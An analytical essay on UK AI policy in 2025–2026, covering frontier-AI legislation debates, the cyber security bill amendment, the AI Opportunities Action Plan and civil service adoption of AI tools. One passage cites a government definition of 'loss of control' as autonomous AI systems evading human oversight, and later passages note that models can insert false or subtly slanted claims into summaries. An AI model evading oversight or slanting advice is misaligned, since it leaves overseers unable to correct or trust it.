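In October 2026 Narayan, the Burnham government's AI minister, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London, that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors in 1833 to enforce them.

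This is a good argument for state capacity, and the IfG would presumably agree with it. But AISI, unlike the factory inspectors, has no law to enforce. It does have the specialists, so Britain now has something like the reverse of the problem that Narayan described.

### Using a cyber security bill to regulate AI

The nearest thing to new AI legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On the day of the speech, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against cyber and "loss of control" risks from AI, for example by having organisations report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. In the same press release, Narayan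 told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand AI cyber security incidents and stop them happening again. Ministers would set the details later through consultation and secondary legislation, which receives less scrutiny in Parliament than a bill.

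In an opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the same clause very differently, arguing that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If so, the government was using a cyber security bill to seek some of the powers over developers that it had put off seeking openly since 2024. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a government can take a wide power and say that it plans to use it narrowly. The clause's effect would depend on the secondary legislation.

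The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later.

Many parliamentarians wanted something more direct. In September a group of peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which confirms that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and identifies ten gaps. The government has no legal right of access to models, for instance, and no power to halt a release. Developers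 have no general duty to report incidents, and whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The committee recommended a combination of laws, including a duty on AI developers to prevent harm, new digital rights and criminal penalties for misusing models. It also wanted an international convention.

Several of its proposals closely resemble what the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for in 2023. They also show a limit of the IfG's explainer from the same year, in which it asked whether regulators would have the skills to supervise AI. That is still a fair question for the bank and the hospital. But most of the gaps the committee identified concern the developer, and even a skilled regulator cannot inspect a model without a legal right to see it.

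### The fear of losing access

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, which he thought would be counter-productive. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He defended Britain's reliance on oversight by sector, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. This is essentially the approach of the 2023 white paper.

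The policy had survived a change of party and two changes of prime minister, but the main reason for it had changed. In 2024 ministers said that they did not yet understand the risks well enough to legislate. Reynolds argued instead that Britain depends on American companies, which might withhold their models. Research can improve ministers' understanding of the risks, and AISI has done a good deal of it, but it cannot solve the problem of dependence, which probably gets worse as British businesses and public services rely more heavily on those models.

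The fear has some basis. Constantin cites a *Guardian* report that officials thought AISI might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created, which would leave the government knowing less than it does now. But the risk surely depends on what the law requires. A company might well delay a British release if it had to wait months for official approval, but it seems much less likely to leave the country because it had to report serious incidents. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against compulsory testing than against most of the committee's other proposals.

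Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU is the obvious test of which of them is right, since its rules bind the same American developers. But the EU market is much larger, so companies have more to lose by leaving it. Burnham's government hopes to avoid the choice by agreeing common standards through the G20 in 2027. If the Ada Lovelace Institute was right about international agreements, Britain will still need a domestic law to make those standards work.

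## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the civil service's ability to deliver it

Reynolds gave Britain's dependence on American models as a reason not to legislate. That dependence deepens as more British organisations use the models, and the government has been trying to increase their use since January 2025. That month it published the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in which Matt Clifford, chair of the state research funder ARIA, made 50 recommendations for building AI in Britain and spreading it through the economy and public services.

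Clifford wanted the state to provide the foundations for AI, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation. He wanted public services to adopt AI quickly and encourage businesses to follow. He also wanted Britain to have leading AI companies, so that it would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would invest in such companies and offer them public data, sites for computing and help with hiring from abroad.

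The plan's best-known target is to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. Starmer later described this as expanding "UK compute capacity" twentyfold, a much bigger claim, since Clifford expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of what Britain uses. The target is smaller than it sounds, because Clifford assumed that AI's computing needs would keep growing fourfold each year, and at that rate a twentyfold increase covers a little over two years of growth. But he also expected a pound spent on chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing, so twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much in chips at 2030 prices.

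Clifford proposed an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" for public services. Officials would first look for problems that AI might solve, with an AI lead for each of the government's five missions. They would then build or buy a prototype quickly, evaluate it and publish the results. Finally, a central service with senior backing and its own money would spread the successful pilots to other organisations. The last stage matters because a tool may save a little in each of 20 organisations but not enough in any one to justify the cost of rolling it out.

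Clifford's evidence for AI's benefits was fairly thin. His estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 came from a report on Google's impact in the UK, and his claim that AI assistants save employees up to 20% of their time came from interviews with business leaders.

The IfG does not appear to have published a comment devoted to the plan. *Whitehall Monitor 2025* went to press on the day the plan came out and did not cover it. The IfG held a panel event on data centres and computing, *How can government help deliver a globally competitive AI infrastructure*. The IfG's judgement on the plan is therefore mostly about the civil service that had to carry it out.

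### What counts as progress

The government replied the same day in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations and partly agreed to two, one on licensing British cultural material to train AI and one on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. For the remaining recommendation, on copyright, it pointed to a consultation.

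A year later, in *One Year On* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. The figure is less impressive than it seems, because many of the commitments were modest. For example, Clifford had asked for a service to scale up successful pilots, but DSIT had agreed only to "scope the development" of such a service, which it could do without scaling up any pilots.

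Still, some of the progress was real. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol started work in July 2025. A third of the chest X-rays taken in the health service, or 2.4 million scans, now involved AI. The government had also named five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But it still had to bring the zones "from designation to delivery", so most of that investment and most of those jobs were yet to come.

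Progress with the government's own tools was slower. Minute, which writes up meetings, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, was due to reach every council by spring 2026. Another planning tool, which the government hoped would halve the time needed for the simplest applications, was still out to tender.

In January 2025 DSIT promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. Its update, *One Year On*, covers AISI's staff and its tests of 30 models but mentions neither the law nor AISI's legal status.

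### Four obstacles and a pension system

Before Clifford reported, the IfG had looked at the difficulty of scaling up pilots. In their 2024 comment, which drew on the Scott Logic roundtables and published material, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill found a wide range of experiments. The Royal Navy was using AI to talk to potential recruits, and the Office for National Statistics was using it to categorise written survey answers. Caddy, a tool built with the charity Citizens Advice, helped advisers answer questions from the public.

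Officials can speak frankly at private roundtables, but those who attend an event on AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill partly corrected for this by citing a National Audit Office survey in which fewer than a quarter of government bodies had an AI strategy.

The discussion covered four obstacles: legacy IT, the lack of an agreed way to evaluate pilots, uncertainty over who could decide to expand them, and public trust. One example of legacy IT is the 1988 computer system that holds pension records. An AI assistant would need those records to answer pensioners' questions about their payments.

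The assistant would need each person's current record. Officials could run a convincing pilot on a few hundred records extracted and cleaned by hand, but a live service would need a reliable connection to a system built in the 1980s. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, quotes Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, on a pilot that failed at this point. Deploying the tool meant changing several connected systems, and nobody could say with confidence what the changes would break.

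The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reported that 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems on the government's priority list still had no funding for repairs. The IfG's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* warned that as a system ages, fewer people know how to maintain it, and the firms that do can charge more. The IfG feared that departments in a hurry would build AI on top of these ageing systems and become even more dependent on those firms.

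Even if engineers solved the data problem, officials would still have to decide whether the assistant was good enough. If one team measured how quickly it answered questions, another how accurately, and a third whether pensioners liked using it, their results could not be compared. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill wanted a consistent measure of success, and ministers who would tolerate failed pilots. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that DSIT still had no systematic way to gather and share lessons from pilots. The IfG found much the same in January 2026, and noted that GDS had not published details of all the AI tools it had tried itself.

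Even a clear success would need someone with the authority to expand it. The Public Accounts Committee was "seriously concerned" that DSIT lacked the leverage to change how other departments worked, and suggested placing a senior GDS official in each one.

The last obstacle is trust, which is harder for government than for a company because people cannot switch to another provider for services such as the state pension. The usual safeguard is to have an official check what the AI produces. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill noted that this safeguard is weak because busy people have good reason to trust a tool more and more. Better technology may make the problem worse, since an official who has approved 500 correct answers in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Publishing details of the tools would help outsiders to check them, but by January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 such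 records on the government's website.

### The tool that did spread

The IfG's best example of successful scaling is Assist, which writes first drafts for government press and communications staff. The Government Communication Service, which built Assist, says 70% of eligible users had adopted it by May 2025. Its staff had to take a course before using it, and the team published what it had learned, including the risks. The IfG researcher Heloise Dunlop told Bowie that Assist worked because an established team had built it for its own profession and already understood the problems it wanted to solve.

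The Government Communication Service had scaled Assist without GDS, which is slightly awkward for the Institute for Government (IfG) because it wanted stronger leadership from the centre. The IfG accepted that departments should be free to run their own pilots, and asked the centre mainly to keep an overview and pass on lessons. That seems right, and it is a smaller role than the one Clifford had in mind. But Assist was also an easier case than the pension assistant, because a press officer can check a draft press release by reading it and the tool does not need access to anybody's records.

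Harder projects need specialists, and the civil service is short of them. In *Whitehall Monitor 2025*, the Institute for Government put the government's digital and data profession at 4.8% of the civil service. A year later it calculated a figure of 5.3% from official staffing statistics, counting part-timers by the hours they work. The profession had grown by 152% since 2016 but had still missed its 6% target for 2025. Starmer then set a much harder target of having one in ten officials in technology and digital roles within five years. This looks ambitious, since about half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. AISI avoided this problem with special hiring rules that most teams do not have.

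The government wanted every public body to have a digital leader on its executive committee by 2026. The IfG checked departmental websites in December 2025 and found such a leader in only seven of the 17 main departments. The Treasury, the Home Office and the culture department had none. The culture department took over GDS seven months later, when Burnham abolished DSIT.

DSIT itself lacked stable leadership. Its interim government chief digital officer had left and not been replaced, its directors general for AI and for digital infrastructure were both temporary, and it was offering the next chief technology officer a 12-month contract. In the 2025 edition the IfG had called DSIT "slightly peripheral" in Whitehall but thought it logical to move GDS there. By 2026 the IfG praised DSIT's diagnosis of the state's digital problems but doubted that the department could solve them. The staffing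 evidence supports that doubt well, but it also weakens the IfG's later case for keeping the department.

### How much time AI saves

Ministers' hopes for AI depend heavily on saving money. In January 2025 the government estimated that digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion, mainly by simplifying processes and automating manual work. The IfG called the basis for this figure "ambiguous at best". Departments' efficiency plans were more cautious. Almost three quarters mentioned AI, but the Treasury, for example, expected AI and automation to save it £6 million by 2028/29.

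Most of the evidence on time savings is self-reported by officials. Ministers told Parliament that people in a trial of an AI assistant saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it. However, 17% noticed no clear saving. In a GDS trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 72% of users said it made them more productive.

The largest survey suggests smaller time savings. The *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) asked officials in autumn 2025 how much time they thought they had saved by using AI tools, and 27% reported saving at least an hour a week. The trial average was 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week. The gap is large, probably in part because everyone in the trial had the tool, while the survey included officials who rarely or never used AI.

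The 27% is the median score across 102 organisations, so a tiny agency counts for as much as the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). DSIT scored 57%, while HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions, which employ very large numbers of people, scored 22%. The share of all officials who save an hour is therefore probably a little lower than 27%. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reported scores as low as 6.5%, at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service.

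Dunlop was struck by the contrast between these savings and what officials expected to happen next. She cited slightly different figures, saying that about 26% saved more than an hour a week and 71% expected AI to change their job significantly within five years. The official figure for the second question is 76%, again for the middle organisation. "What do they think is going to change?" she asked Bowie. She pointed out that the departments with the most frontline work saved the least time, because a work coach in a job centre still has to see one person after another. Her big question was whether all this was "just hype".

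The survey does not settle that question. Officials may expect change because they have seen how quickly the tools are improving, in which case small savings in 2025 are a poor guide to savings in 2030. They may equally be repeating what ministers keep telling them. But Dunlop's point about frontline work is strong, because the departments with the lowest savings employ many of the people whose time the government most wants to free up.

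A more basic problem with all of these figures is that people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. The Institute for Government cites a study from outside government in which experienced software developers took longer with AI but believed they had been faster. An official who gets a draft in ten seconds will remember that more vividly than the half hour spent correcting it. Officials' estimates also leave out the time of colleagues, who may have to read a longer document or fix a mistake the author missed.

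Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show how staff used that time. A caseworker who saves two hours a week might clear more cases, which benefits the public, or attend more meetings, in which case the department has paid for the software and got little in return. The business department checked in its own Copilot trial whether time savings were improving productivity and found no robust evidence that they were.

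A department could measure the benefits better by giving a tool to half of its caseworkers, chosen at random, and comparing how many cases each group completed and how many decisions were overturned on appeal. This would be slower than a questionnaire, but it would test whether the £45 billion is plausible. Some published figures are already more concrete than a general survey. The Ministry of Justice used a transcription tool for more than 150,000 probation meetings and put the saving at over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. Probation officers could also give more attention to the person in front of them, which may matter more than the time saved.

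### The training that AI may take away

Saving time with AI can also make it harder for officials to build expertise, as the IfG described in its 2025 paper on policy making. Officials who advise ministers have traditionally started by gathering evidence, summarising it and turning it into recommendations. Language models are now very good at these tasks, which leaves officials to check the results and add information the models lack. But officials need expertise to check the results, and they used to build it by doing the work that the models now do.

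A new official advising on how to make hospitals more efficient can get a competent summary of the research from a model within a minute. The summary may also contain a plausible but false claim, or subtly favour an option the minister would reject. A colleague with ten years in health policy would probably notice both problems, and would know which waiting-time targets hospitals have learned to game. The new official would not, and would learn little by accepting the model's summary each time.

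The Institute for Government paper offers two remedies. The civil service could reserve some basic tasks for junior officials, even though AI would do them faster. Or it could find new ways to build expertise, such as having senior officials train juniors much as law firm partners do, or sending future policy makers to work on the front line first. The author suggests starting with reserved tasks, because they fit the way departments already work, and piloting the more ambitious ideas.

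Reserving tasks for junior officials would be easier to introduce than frontline postings but probably harder to keep up, because a minister who can get a summary from an AI tool in seconds will not wait two days for a junior official to write one. Frontline postings look more promising because they would give officials knowledge that nobody has written down, which the paper argues policy makers will increasingly need to offer. In *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*, Urban, also an IfG researcher, wanted the civil service to develop agency and determination in its future leaders through performance management, role models or training.

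Some of the paper's claims about language models are now out of date. It describes agents that can carry out several steps towards a goal as a future development, but they are now widely used. It also says that models tend towards standard answers and struggle with new ideas or recent developments. Models now routinely search for recent material, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so it is hard to argue that it cannot produce anything original. Policy is a different test, though, because nobody can check a hospital reform the way a computer checks a proof.

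The paper's account of AI's other limits remains more accurate. Models still produce false information, and a fluent draft can still hide a political choice. Models also lack much of the unwritten knowledge of how a hospital or a department works, though officials' advantage here may shrink as they let AI transcribe their meetings and read their emails.

The case for protecting junior officials' training therefore remains strong, but somebody has to decide which skills the civil service should keep. Its Strategic Workforce Plan was supposed to set these out, but in July 2026 Dunlop told Bowie that the IfG was still waiting for it.
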